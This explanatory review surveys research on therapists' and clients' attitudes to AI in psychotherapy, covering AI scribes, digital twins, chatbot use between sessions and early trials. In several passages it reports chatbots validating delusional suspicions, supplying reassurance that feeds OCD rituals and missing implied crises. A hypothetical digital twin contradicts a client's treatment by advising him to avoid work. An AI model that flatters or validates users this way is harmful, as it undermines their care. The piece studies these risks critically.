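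In Germany, Vera Goer and Julian Schwarz studied psychotherapists' experiences with AI documentation in *KI-Dokumentation in der Psychotherapie* (2026). According to *KI in der Psychotherapie* (Langer, 2025), a notice from a company that develops such software, Goer led the interviews at Brandenburg Medical School, which planned them for January to July 2025 and intended to use them to recommend improvements to the software. Blease and colleagues, who include Schwarz, cite the study as a sign that therapists increasingly see AI documentation as a practical way to reduce paperwork while keeping their attention on the patient. This agrees with the American interviews.

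Companies report even higher satisfaction among users. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (2026), a study by the online therapy company Talkspace of its own AI notes, found that about 98% of therapists' ratings were positive. All of its authors work for the company, and the therapists were rating individual notes, not AI in general.

Other researchers have asked people to react to tools they have not used. For *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, interviewers gave physicians two or three hypothetical cases, such as a chatbot that provides CBT or a tool that identifies patients at risk of suicide. For *Use of artificial intelligence in psychiatric research and practice*, Buhr, Fischer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 German experts in psychiatry, computer science and philosophy. The experts' views depended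 on whether they thought machines could replicate human capacities.

Therapists who have used AI therefore tend to talk about storage, errors and time saved, while those who imagine using it talk more about what a machine can be. The users had mostly used AI for notes, and the others were often imagining an AI therapist, so this difference doesn't show that experience eases therapists' concerns. A fairer comparison would look at views of the same kind of tool. Among the American participants, the man who could delete his transcripts trusted his AI scribe, while a woman who did not know where her clients' information would go did not want one. Even here, he may have trusted the tool before he used it.

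In the survey by Johnson and colleagues, 142 respondents had let AI talk to clients. Of these, 43% rated AI better than a human at it and 37% rated it worse. Clinicians who expected the chatbot to do badly probably never tried it, so the ratings may be skewed in AI's favour. Hlynsson and colleagues compared patients who had used an AI treatment with psychologists who imagined a digital twin, but the two groups differ in much more than their experience with AI.

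One of the American therapists had talked to a chatbot herself and felt real comfort, but she still doubted that her profession should move in that direction. She wondered whether making AI more human "somehow cheapens our experience of being human".

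## What therapists write in their own words

An open comment box lets therapists raise topics that an interviewer might not ask about. In autumn 2026, two research groups published analyses of written answers. One group studied 354 comments from therapists in 25 countries. The other studied 1,551 free-text answers from 808 Swedish psychologists and psychology students about two hypothetical AI tools.

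### 354 comments

Blease and colleagues surveyed 766 therapists and, after the structured questions, included an optional prompt: "Please add any comments about this topic or the survey." They asked for one or two brief comments. 354 therapists left substantive comments, which averaged 45 words and totaled 16,021.

Two of the researchers, Blease and John Torous, read all the comments several times, coded them and grouped the codes into four themes with 11 subthemes.

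| Theme | Subthemes |
|---|---|
| The therapeutic relationship | Human presence is irreplaceable; therapy is partly bodily and unconscious; AI offers a "pseudorelationship" |
| Conditional usefulness | Notes and reports; educational materials and support between sessions; reflection, supervision and case formulation |
| Harm | Confidentiality and distrust of institutions; danger to vulnerable clients; deskilling of therapists |
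| Training and rules | Unfamiliarity with AI and the need for training specific to therapy; gaps in regulation and ethical guidance |

Blease and colleagues call the relationship the most prominent theme, but their table of themes has no counts, so readers can't tell how common it was. Therapists repeatedly wrote that "AI will never replace human connection", or something close to it. Although this is worded as a prediction, the reasons they gave were mostly about what AI cannot do. Psychodynamic and psychoanalytic therapists were especially emphatic, arguing that transference and countertransference require a human therapist. The researchers warn that because the prompt was so broad, the comments may reflect opinions from the media or the profession as well as experience, and the repeated use of a stock phrase is consistent with this.

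About 53% of the commenters had used generative AI in their practice, close to the rate in the whole sample. Although the study covered 25 countries, all but nine of the commenters worked in high-income ones.

### Notes, but not therapy

The therapists generally accepted AI for supporting work and rejected it for direct therapeutic work. Documentation was the most widely accepted use. Several said an AI scribe let them attend to the client instead of their notes, but some had cut back on scribes or stopped using them because they worried about data protection. Many thought recording a session was far more serious than using AI to draft a worksheet that mentions no client, and that recording needed the client's explicit consent.

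Therapists found clients' use of AI easiest to defend between sessions, when no professional was available. A smaller group of therapists used AI as a sounding board for anonymised cases, and the experienced ones among them described this as an addition to supervision.

Few commenters mentioned treatment planning, although about four in ten of the AI users in the same survey had used AI for it. Blease and colleagues suggest that therapists may see this use as professionally borderline and prefer not to disclose it. Respondents may instead have felt no need to mention planning because they had already ticked a box for it. But they had also ticked a box for session notes and still wrote about notes at length, so some reticence about planning is plausible.

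### Losing a skill, or never learning it

Some commenters feared that routine use of AI would erode therapists' clinical reasoning, creativity and habit of reflection. Van Zyl (2026) explains how this might happen in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A psychologist normally forms several explanations of a client's problem and tests them against what the client says. If software proposes a diagnosis first, she gets less practice at this and may come to doubt her own judgement when it differs from the software's.

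Van Zyl extends the argument to notes. Writing a note requires a therapist to decide what mattered in the session, so one who only edits an AI draft may reflect less and remember the case less well. If that is right, AI note-writing, the use of AI that therapists accept most readily, matters more to their work than it seems to. But a therapist who uses an AI scribe still spends hours a week talking to clients, so she would lose more practice at summarising and interpreting sessions than at conducting them.

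The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. In a 2025 Polish study, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. Van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration of skill loss.

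The study is weaker than that suggests. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics pointed out that it covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting any loss is.

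A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from those at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

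Better evidence that AI can get in the way of learning comes from arithmetic rather than therapy. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 members of the public. In the second experiment, one group worked through 11 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had been given the assistant answered 71% correctly, compared with 77% for the others.

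How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Liu and colleagues did not assign people to ask for one or the other, so the people who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. The session also lasted only about 15 minutes. Still, a trainee therapist who asks ChatGPT to explain a client's panic attacks is skipping practice in much the same way as someone who asks an assistant for the answer to a fraction problem.

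In *Generative AI in psychiatric education*, psychiatric educators say they already see learners increasingly defaulting to AI answers instead of struggling with a complicated case. They worry that these learners will never learn to work out possible diagnoses. These are teachers' observations, without a comparison group.

None of these studies tested therapists. They give little reason to think that an AI scribe will ruin an experienced therapist's judgement, but they support having trainees form their own view of a case before they consult software. Many commenters wanted AI training specific to therapy. But Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy, so training may not be enough to protect a therapist's judgement.

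### "Compared to what?"

Blease and colleagues criticise the commenters for largely ignoring what chatbots should be compared with, since many people's alternative is no help at all. They cite some evidence that generative AI reduces symptoms of depression and anxiety. The commenters also said little about the harm that ordinary therapy can do. The researchers consider some of the literature on AI-induced psychosis overstated, but they call client dependency a credible risk and want dedicated studies of people with psychosis or eating disorders.

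The criticism is partly unfair. The survey called for a comment or two, which is a poor format for weighing alternatives, and a therapist is responsible for her own clients, not for everyone who cannot find a therapist. But her work gives her a skewed view. She may meet clients whose reliance on a chatbot delayed treatment, but rarely people who felt better after using one and never sought therapy.

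Blease and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether therapists neglected the comparison out of concern for patients or out of professional self-interest. The same doubt applies to the line therapists draw between notes and therapy. A cautious therapist would draw it there because notes are usually less risky to hand over to AI than a conversation with a suicidal client. But a therapist protecting her income would do the same, since AI would handle the paperwork and she would keep the sessions that clients pay for.

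Researchers could try to separate the two motives by asking therapists about a free chatbot for people who could never afford therapy. Such a chatbot would take almost no work away from therapists, so their objections would be harder to attribute to self-interest. A therapist with a selfish motive can still be right about the danger. The study's researchers also have views of their own. Blease, one of the two people who coded the comments, published a book in 2025 on how doctors can fail patients and how AI could save lives.

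### Sorting 1,551 answers by their words

In the Swedish survey, Hlynsson and colleagues asked psychologists to imagine a digital twin of themselves that clients could talk to between sessions or whenever the psychologist was unavailable. They then asked them to imagine simulated patients, such as a person in crisis, on whom psychologists could practise. They received 783 usable answers about the twin and 768 about the simulated patients, mostly from the same people.

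The researchers sorted the answers using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds words that tend to appear together. If "role-play", "training" and "education" often occur in the same answers, the program groups those words into a topic. The program does not interpret the topics, so the researchers named each one after reading the answers that fitted it best.

The program treats every answer as a mixture of topics. It might score one answer as 70% about training and 30% about risk. A topic's weight is its average score across all answers.

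| Topic | Weight in answers about the digital twin | Weight in answers about simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for training | 10.0% | 52.7% |
| Conditions for acceptance, and authorship | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Loss of human contact | 26.3% | 19.5% |
| Usefulness weighed against risk | 23.6% | 18.8% |

The 40% is the average share of each answer devoted to the topic, not the share of psychologists who objected to a digital twin. The weight would be 40% if two people each devoted 40% of their answers to authorship, or if one devoted 80% and the other none. The method also ignores word order and negation, so "a risk" and "not a risk" count as nearly the same.

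Some of the contrast between the columns comes from the questions, because people asked about a twin or about training will use those words in their answers. The researchers also chose four topics because they were easy to interpret, although ten scored better on a standard measure of coherence. The weights are therefore a rough guide to what people wrote about, and the answers are better evidence of what they thought.

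### Practising on simulated patients

Respondents were most enthusiastic about simulated patients. One called the idea "worth its weight in gold", because psychologists usually learn on real clients and often get no feedback. Others expected the simulated patients to be stereotyped, or thought no simulation could reproduce the anxiety in the room when a psychologist has to decide whether a suicidal patient can go home.

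The remark about feedback has some experimental support. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counsellors practised counselling AI patients by text during a 75-minute session. The half who also received AI feedback on their replies got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. Those who practised without feedback became less empathic, by about half a standard deviation.

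Louie and colleagues suspect that the simulated patients taught the counsellors this. The patients reacted sceptically to advice, so the counsellors gave less of it. But the patients responded much the same whether or not a counsellor showed empathy, so the counsellors who had no feedback stopped making the effort. Software scored the counsellors' skills, and no group practised with classmates or actors, so the study cannot show whether AI patients are better or worse than ordinary role play. It suggests, though, that an AI tool most therapists consider harmless can teach bad habits.

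### Answering for words one did not say

The respondents were much warier of a digital twin. Those who might accept one wanted clients to know when they were talking to it, and wanted to control and check what it said. One wrote, "I want to be able to control what 'I' say to my client," but doubted that AI would allow this. Another could not vouch for a twin's advice and expected to have to "answer for something I haven't done".

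Several psychologists would accept an AI assistant for their clients but not an AI twin of themselves. The same software might run both, so their objection is to the use of their name and manner. A more capable model would be less likely to give bad advice, but the psychologist still wouldn't have chosen its words.

Therapists are sometimes responsible for words that are not their own. A supervisor, for example, shares responsibility for what her trainee tells a client, but the trainee speaks under his own name, and she can ask him why he said it. A therapist who records a relaxation exercise for clients has at least spoken every word of it.

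Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that the name "digital twin" makes the problem worse, because it encourages people to trust the system too much and to disclose more than they should. Developers typically build a digital twin by training a general-purpose model on a person's writing, letting it look things up in the person's documents, or both. When this material does not cover a question, the model may fall back on its general knowledge, and a client could hear generic advice in his therapist's voice.

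They also cite an experiment in which readers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett could largely tell his answers from those of a model trained on his work. That experiment dates from 2024 at the latest, and newer models may imitate people better. If they do, authorship would become a bigger problem, because clients would find it harder to remember that their therapist was not there.

Companies already sell such twins. Menthra offers therapists an "AI twin" that checks in with clients around the clock, and says it can build one within 24 hours. The therapist approves the twin before it goes live and receives 70% of the revenue from its sessions. Menthra says the product does not replace therapists and that their income "no longer stops when your availability does". Twise's *AI Twin for Therapists & Counsellors* stays closer to the therapist's own writing, such as her explanations of CBT and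 her worksheets.

The Swedish psychologists' conditions resemble those that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed for digital twins, which are software copies of a person. Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* lists their five conditions, which include consent, transparency and steps to limit harm, though a twin could meet these three and still give bad advice.

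### Two in the morning

Suppose a man with social anxiety has to give a presentation at work on Thursday. His therapist has spent six weeks encouraging him not to avoid situations like this, because avoidance keeps the fear going. At two o'clock on Thursday morning, he writes to her digital twin that he can't face it. The twin replies, in her warm, slightly dry manner, that he should be kind to himself and call in sick. He calls in sick and feels enormous relief.

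The company's software wrote the advice. The therapist supplied her notes on method and samples of her style, and she approved the twin after reading some trial conversations, but she never saw this advice. The client knew he was writing to software, but the advice sounded like the therapist's, and he took it partly because he trusts her.

While the therapist slept, only the client knew what the twin had told him, though the company's computers had a record. An alert for dangerous language probably would not have gone off, since nothing in the exchange suggested suicide. If she gets a summary before Friday's session, she may read only that he felt anxious about work and discussed looking after himself. She could then praise him for coping well without learning that he had stayed at home.

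Responsibility is harder to assign. The company designed a system that could contradict the treatment. The therapist let the company use her name, perhaps for a share of the fee, and let the system advise her clients at hours when she could not check it. She is responsible for that decision and for what she does once she finds out about the contradiction, even though she did not choose the system's words. The client is the least responsible because he followed advice given as part of his treatment. Legal liability is a separate question for professional codes and the courts.

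On Friday the client tells his therapist, "You said I should stay home." If she answers that it wasn't her, he may wonder what else said in her name he should ignore. If she says it was, she has to take back something she never said. If a stand-alone chatbot had given him the same bad advice, they could have discussed it as someone else's.

She could limit the damage by having the twin only guide exercises she had already set, and by reading full transcripts instead of summaries. But reading transcripts takes time, and a therapist with 40 clients might soon stop doing it.

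### Patients who liked having it at night

Hlynsson and colleagues also analysed telephone interviews with 11 patients who had used an AI treatment for social anxiety in a Swedish trial. One said the AI followed up immediately, whereas weeks could pass between appointments with a psychologist. Patients liked that they could write in the evening, when a problem was fresh, instead of "storing up" issues for a weekly appointment. One praised the AI's "unfathomable patience" in explaining things again and again.

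One patient thought the AI was needlessly upbeat, and another said it seemed "cast in a mold". Like the psychologists, the patients felt that something was missing from the relationship.

Patients found the AI convenient, but psychologists saw a risk of dependency. One psychologist wrote that "there is a purpose in not having the psychologist's support all the time", because clients become independent by managing alone. However, the two groups were judging different uses of AI. The psychologists imagined an avatar that would fill the gaps between their own sessions, while the patients had received their treatment from the AI and had no weekly therapist to become independent of.

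The eleven people interviewed had agreed to AI treatment and then volunteered to talk about it, so they were likely to be fairly positive. Researchers also cannot tell from the interviews whether these patients had become dependent on the program, since a patient who relies on it too much may describe it as very helpful. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients for some months after they lost access to it.

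The disagreement is sharper over social anxiety. Most people with the condition never seek treatment, and those who do typically wait about 16 years, so a program they can use in private may reach people whom therapists do not. But using it in private can become a way to avoid other people, the habit that treatment is supposed to break. One patient had not told friends about the AI therapist, fearing that they would question it, but had discussed the stigma of AI therapy with the AI.

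## When clients or therapists bring a chatbot into therapy

A client can start using a chatbot alongside therapy without telling anyone. The American Psychological Association invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists to complete a survey in April 2026, and 1,242 did. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that more than three-quarters of respondents had patients who discussed AI in therapy, and Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* gives the figure as 77%.

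### What psychologists hear about

Of the psychologists surveyed, 39% had talked with patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional. Some psychologists had patients who used chatbots for friendship (22%) or intimate relationships (13%).

These are percentages of psychologists, not of patients. If every psychologist saw 30 patients and only one patient in 20 mentioned AI, about 79% of psychologists would have at least one patient who did (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). So the 77% could be accurate even if very few patients talk about AI. Many more could be using it without telling their psychologist.

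The share of clients who use AI without telling their therapist is uncertain. In November 2026, the European therapy platform It's Complicated published a survey of 324 clients and people seeking therapy, along with 300 therapists. The psychotherapist Balick (2026), in *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*, reports its main finding inconsistently. He writes in the headline that six in ten clients who use AI do not tell their therapist, but in the text that six in ten do, which would still leave about four in ten who do not.

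Among the American psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had patients who felt supported or validated by a chatbot, and 41% had patients who used one to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree, and 15% had patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions. A psychologist could report any of these effects after seeing it in one patient, and patients are more likely to bring up a chatbot in a session if they are having trouble with it.

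Just over half of the psychologists (54%) were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, and 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so, so at least 47% must have given both answers. A psychologist could, for example, be happy for one client to practise small talk with ChatGPT but alarmed that another asks it whether his neighbours are spying on him. Almost all (97%) thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, though this doesn't show how likely they thought it was. In the same survey, 24% expected patients to prefer chatbots one day.

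British practitioners have similar worries. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. The most common worry Newton lists was the lack of clinical oversight (88%), with inaccurate information close behind (87%).

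### A second adviser

A woman who discusses her marriage with her therapist can also discuss it with ChatGPT between sessions. Her therapist may find that she has already decided what is wrong with her husband, and may not know how she reached that conclusion. Balick fears that complaining to a chatbot about a partner can harden a client's view of the partner and make the relationship more difficult to repair.

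He also argues that AI is the wrong kind of "third" in therapy. The psychoanalyst Thomas Ogden used the term "analytic third" for something that therapist and client create together and that belongs to neither alone. Balick thinks this shared space loosens the client's fixed ideas, while a chatbot makes them more rigid. In the European survey, 69% of clients shared his worry that AI reinforces their thinking instead of challenging it.

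However, clients have always taken advice from people their therapist never meets. A sister or best friend also hears one side of the story and often takes that side, as does the therapist. Unlike a chatbot, a friend may know the client's husband and eventually gets tired of the subject. But a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, so if the client is willing to share it, her therapist can read exactly what the chatbot told her, which is rarely possible with advice from a sister or friend.

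### Support at all hours

Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health, told Scientific American that her patients of college age or younger often talk about using AI. They like being able to ask it questions in the middle of the night. Therapists worry that such clients will never learn to get through a bad night alone. Balick cites the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut, who argued that people grow through "optimal frustration", when a parent or therapist mostly understands them but sometimes fails to in ways they can tolerate.

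Some therapists recommend chatbots because they can offer frequent support, which is also why others distrust them. In Jewish World Review's *AI for therapy*, a clinician named Savell says she suggests that some clients talk through anxiety, relationships or parenting with a chatbot between sessions. She thinks these clients may need support more often than a weekly appointment, or even a friend, can provide.

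Savell's clients use a chatbot with their therapist's knowledge, so client and therapist can agree on what it is for and when to stop using it. This addresses much of the boundary objection, which is about contact that nobody has agreed on. Dependency remains a concern, because a client can come to rely too much on a chatbot even if her therapist recommended it.

### Good advice that undoes the treatment

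A chatbot's answers can be accurate and still work against a client's therapy. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people try to relieve intrusive fears through rituals or reassurance. Reassurance from a chatbot can calm them at first but often strengthens the cycle of fear and reassurance-seeking over time.

Suppose a man is terrified of catching a disease from door handles. In a standard treatment, he touches one and then avoids washing his hands or asking anyone whether he is safe, so that he learns to tolerate the doubt. But after touching the handle, he asks ChatGPT about the risk, which is the kind of reassurance the exercise is supposed to prevent him from seeking. ChatGPT correctly tells him that the risk is tiny, and he feels better for ten minutes, then asks again.

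The chatbot's answer was already accurate, so a more accurate one would not help him. The chatbot would have to know about his treatment and refuse to reassure him. He and his therapist could write instructions telling it to do this, but he could get around them by opening a new conversation. Relatives cause the same problem when they reassure someone with OCD, but a therapist can invite them to a session and explain why they should stop.

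### Told to the chatbot, withheld from the therapist

Tom Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says people often tell chatbots things they cannot tell anyone else because they are so worried about being judged. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) gives suicidal thoughts as an example. In the European survey, 47% of clients who used AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and 13% found it harder.

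A therapist judges how much danger a client is in partly from what he says. If he confides in a chatbot and seems cheerful in her office, she may see no need for a safety plan, and the chatbot may not respond well either. Sentio, an organisation that trains therapists, tested six popular chatbots on simulated mental health crises and reports that none met clinical standards. The chatbots did reasonably well when a user stated the crisis outright but worse when they had to infer it.

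A client who tells a chatbot something he is too ashamed to tell his therapist might otherwise have told nobody, so the chatbot hasn't necessarily taken the disclosure away from her. Typing the words once may also make them easier to say aloud later. Some clients of the therapists Kuang and colleagues interviewed found it easier to talk in sessions after using ChatGPT. The important question is whether the client eventually tells his therapist, and she can make that more likely by asking.

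### How to raise the subject

The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy*, an article by Zara Abrams, gives advice on asking patients about their AI use. It adapts recommendations from a 2026 JAMA Psychiatry paper by Saba and Weeks. According to Sentio, whose research the article cites, the reason for asking is that most patients do not mention their AI use unprompted. Some are ashamed of it, but more often they don't realise it is worth bringing up.

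The article recommends four steps:

1. Ask every client, ideally at intake, and make the question ordinary. The therapist might mention that a lot of people use tools like ChatGPT for mental health support, and ask whether the client has tried it.
2. Find out what the chatbot does for the client, who may use it as a confidant, a relationship coach, a journal or a way to practise skills. What he finds helpful can show what is missing elsewhere in his life.
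3. With the client's permission, discuss concerns. Asking whether any replies made him feel worse can open a conversation about bias, misinformation and privacy.
4. Keep the subject open. The client can bring the chatbot's replies to sessions, and the therapist can teach him to write prompts that challenge his thinking.

Saba advises therapists to ask about AI use without judgement, since clients who feel judged won't want to work with them. This may be difficult for therapists who dislike chatbots. In KSJD's *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients* (2026), Insel recommends discussing AI partly so that therapists can warn patients about it, and calls chatbots "the opposite of therapy in so many ways". A client who senses that his therapist holds this view may decide not to mention his chatbot conversations.

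The association has also written a guide that tells chatbot users to check medical information with a health care practitioner, ask the chatbot for other perspectives, and keep AI from interfering with sleep, work or social life. The rules are sensible, but the man with OCD would have trouble following them because asking for one more answer is a symptom of his disorder.

### A small survey on "AI psychosis"

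"AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases in which someone develops delusions, or has existing ones worsen, while talking to a chatbot. The Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members about it in January and February 2026, receiving 97 submissions and tabulating 95. According to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, 62% of those who answered thought the term misleading but the phenomenon concerning. Another 20% simply called it concerning, and 9% thought it overblown.

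The survey's 33.3% figure is hard to interpret because the printed question and the summary describe it differently. The question was whether members had treated any cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms, and 31 of 93 answered yes. According to the summary, these 31 had encountered someone "using AI for mental-health purposes", either directly or through a close colleague. The figure could therefore mean that a third of these clinicians have treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI affected, or that only a third have even heard of a patient using AI, which is far below the association's 77%.

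With 93 answers, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 24% to 43%. The respondents had also joined a society for digital psychiatry, so they probably know more about AI than most clinicians and may like it better. Of these respondents, 40% leaned towards optimism about AI's benefits and 17% towards concern about its risks.

Neither this survey nor the psychologists' reports of delusions can show that chatbots cause psychosis. Someone who is becoming paranoid may turn to a chatbot because they no longer trust people. But several members proposed a mechanism in which the chatbot agrees with a suspicion that a clinician would gently question. One called this a "digital folie à deux", a delusion shared by two. Others asked for studies that follow patients over time, which could show whether the delusions or the heavy chatbot use came first.

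### When the therapist is the one using ChatGPT

Therapists can hide their use of a chatbot too. In September 2025, Laurie Clarke reported in MIT Technology Review on clients who had discovered by accident that their therapists were using ChatGPT. During an online session, the therapist of a Los Angeles man called Declan shared his screen by mistake. Declan watched him type what Declan was saying into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. Declan began repeating the answers to the therapist, who was delighted with his progress. When Declan later confronted him, the therapist wept and explained that he had felt they were stuck.

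Another client, Hope, messaged her therapist about the death of her dog. The reply was kind, but it still had a line at the top from the AI offering a more human version. The therapist had never had a pet and wanted help finding the right words. Hope, who was in therapy partly because she had difficulty trusting people, felt betrayed.

Declan's therapist sent a client's words to an outside company without asking, which raises issues of confidentiality and consent that professional codes cover. Hope's case reveals more about the relationship between client and therapist. The message was kind, and her therapist probably did care. But Hope had taken the words as a sign that her therapist had thought about her loss, and the stray line showed that software had done much of the writing. Her case fits the argument that clients value empathy because it takes effort from the therapist.

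Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports that Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell asked 201 adults from the general population to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable they would find therapy under five conditions. The AI in these scenarios helped with what the therapist said, not with notes.

| Therapist's use of AI | Live video or phone session | Text-based therapy |
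|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Hidden | 1.92 | 1.77 |

Therapy without AI scored 6.57. Disclosed AI use scored about three points lower, and hidden use roughly another one and a half to two points below that. Most of the drop came from the AI use itself, so disclosure helps but does not restore the client's approval. Shaw and Bell conclude that transparency "may be necessary but insufficient".

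These scores give therapists a bad incentive. Disclosing AI use always lowers a therapist's approval, while hiding it lowers her approval only if the client finds out. If she cared only about approval, she would do better to hide the AI than to disclose it as long as the chance of discovery stayed below about 60%, though writing her own replies would earn her more approval than either.

Other professionals face the same problem. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes experiments in which students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when the designers disclosed using AI. Trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves.

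Shaw and Bell's participants only imagined a therapist, so they had no relationship to lose. A real client might forgive a therapist who had helped her for years, or might feel more betrayed because of that history. Interviews with young people about supportive messages suggest why deception hurts. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, one participant compared an undisclosed AI to a cardboard cutout put up in place of a real person, and asked how much more alone anyone could feel.

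Openly using AI can also change a session. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, told Michigan Public (2026) that clients may subtly change what they disclose when they know software is listening. She called the software "essentially a third party", much as Balick describes the chatbot on the client's phone.

### Do clients share the objections?

Future therapists who have also been clients mostly express the same views as therapists. For *Students’ Perspectives on Digital Psychotherapy*, Robitzsch, Lalgi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 German psychology and medical students between March and May 2024. Nine of the students had been in therapy as patients. Sixteen of the 20 stressed the value of human interaction, and few said anything positive about replacing a therapist with AI. But 14 accepted AI as an aid to diagnosis, and 15 favoured supportive tools such as relaxation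 instructions and therapy diaries. The students' training may have shaped these views as much as their experience as patients did.

The general public seems less opposed. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 German adults in 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.72 for chatbots in therapy, 3.23 for AI in diagnosis and 3.3 for support through apps. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the 77 people who had been in therapy and the rest.

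These ratings can be roughly compared with those of the German psychotherapists in Wagner and Schwind's survey, who used a scale from 1 to 6. When their ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the therapists rated treatment by chatbot at about 33, while the public rated chatbots at about 43. Both groups rated AI higher for diagnosis, at 59 for the therapists and 56 for the public. The ten-point gap on chatbots is only suggestive because the questions differed, and many members of the public have tried a chatbot since 2023.

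Clients may also care more about who gives the answer than where it came from. One participant in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, had no problem with a therapist using AI to confirm the right treatment but would dislike it "answering me directly instead of the therapist".

Polls of chatbot use vary widely, largely because they count different people and uses. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study of people who already use generative AI, while *Six in 10 people use AI for mental health advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports an insurer's poll in Ireland. It's Complicated's *AI Report 2025* (2025) covers therapy clients. Scientific American and Sentio cite polls by George Mason University and the health research organisation KFF.

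| Poll | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, cited by Sentio | Adults aged 18 to 29 | Turning to chatbots for mental health support | 28% |
| Study reported by Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health | Nearly a third |
| It's Complicated | Therapy clients | Reflection, journaling or preparation between sessions | 52.4% |
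| George Mason University, cited by Scientific American | People across age groups | Managing stress, anxiety or mental health needs | 54% |
| Insurer's poll reported by Kitson | People in Ireland | Mental health advice | 61% |

By contrast, Jewish World Review cites a study by researchers with OpenAI in which only about 2% of messages to ChatGPT concerned relationships and similar personal matters. This is compatible with the polls, which count people rather than messages. Someone who sends 49 messages a week about work and one about her divorce devotes only 2% of her messages to personal matters, but she would still count in a poll as someone who uses a chatbot for them.

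High use does not show that people prefer chatbots to therapists. In the Irish poll, 45% had seen a mental health professional, so some had probably used both. Uninsured Americans are especially likely to use chatbots, according to Sentio's summary of the KFF poll, and many of them may have had no access to a therapist.

People who have tried both a chatbot and a human therapist are better placed to compare them. Balick cites a 2025 American survey by Sentio in which more than a third of such people found the chatbot more helpful and only about one in four found it less helpful. The sample probably underrepresents people who gave up on chatbots. Balick says this finding makes therapists more nervous than any other when he gives talks, partly because they fear harm to clients and partly because they fear for their own work. He doubts that feeling helped is the same as getting better. One client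 in Portugal said in the European survey that it was comforting to unload thoughts into a chatbot, but that "it's easy to get stuck in a rumination loop".

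## Controlled experiments on AI and human therapy

A client who feels better after three months with a chatbot might have felt better anyway. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to the chatbot or an alternative and comparing the groups. The choice of alternative matters a great deal. Some of the best-known trials have compared AI therapy with a waiting list, and few have compared it with a human therapist.

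### Therabot

Therabot, from Dartmouth College, was the first generative AI chatbot to show clinical benefits for mental health in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited for access. The team had further trained the chatbot's language model on therapy dialogues written for the purpose, and staff monitored its conversations.

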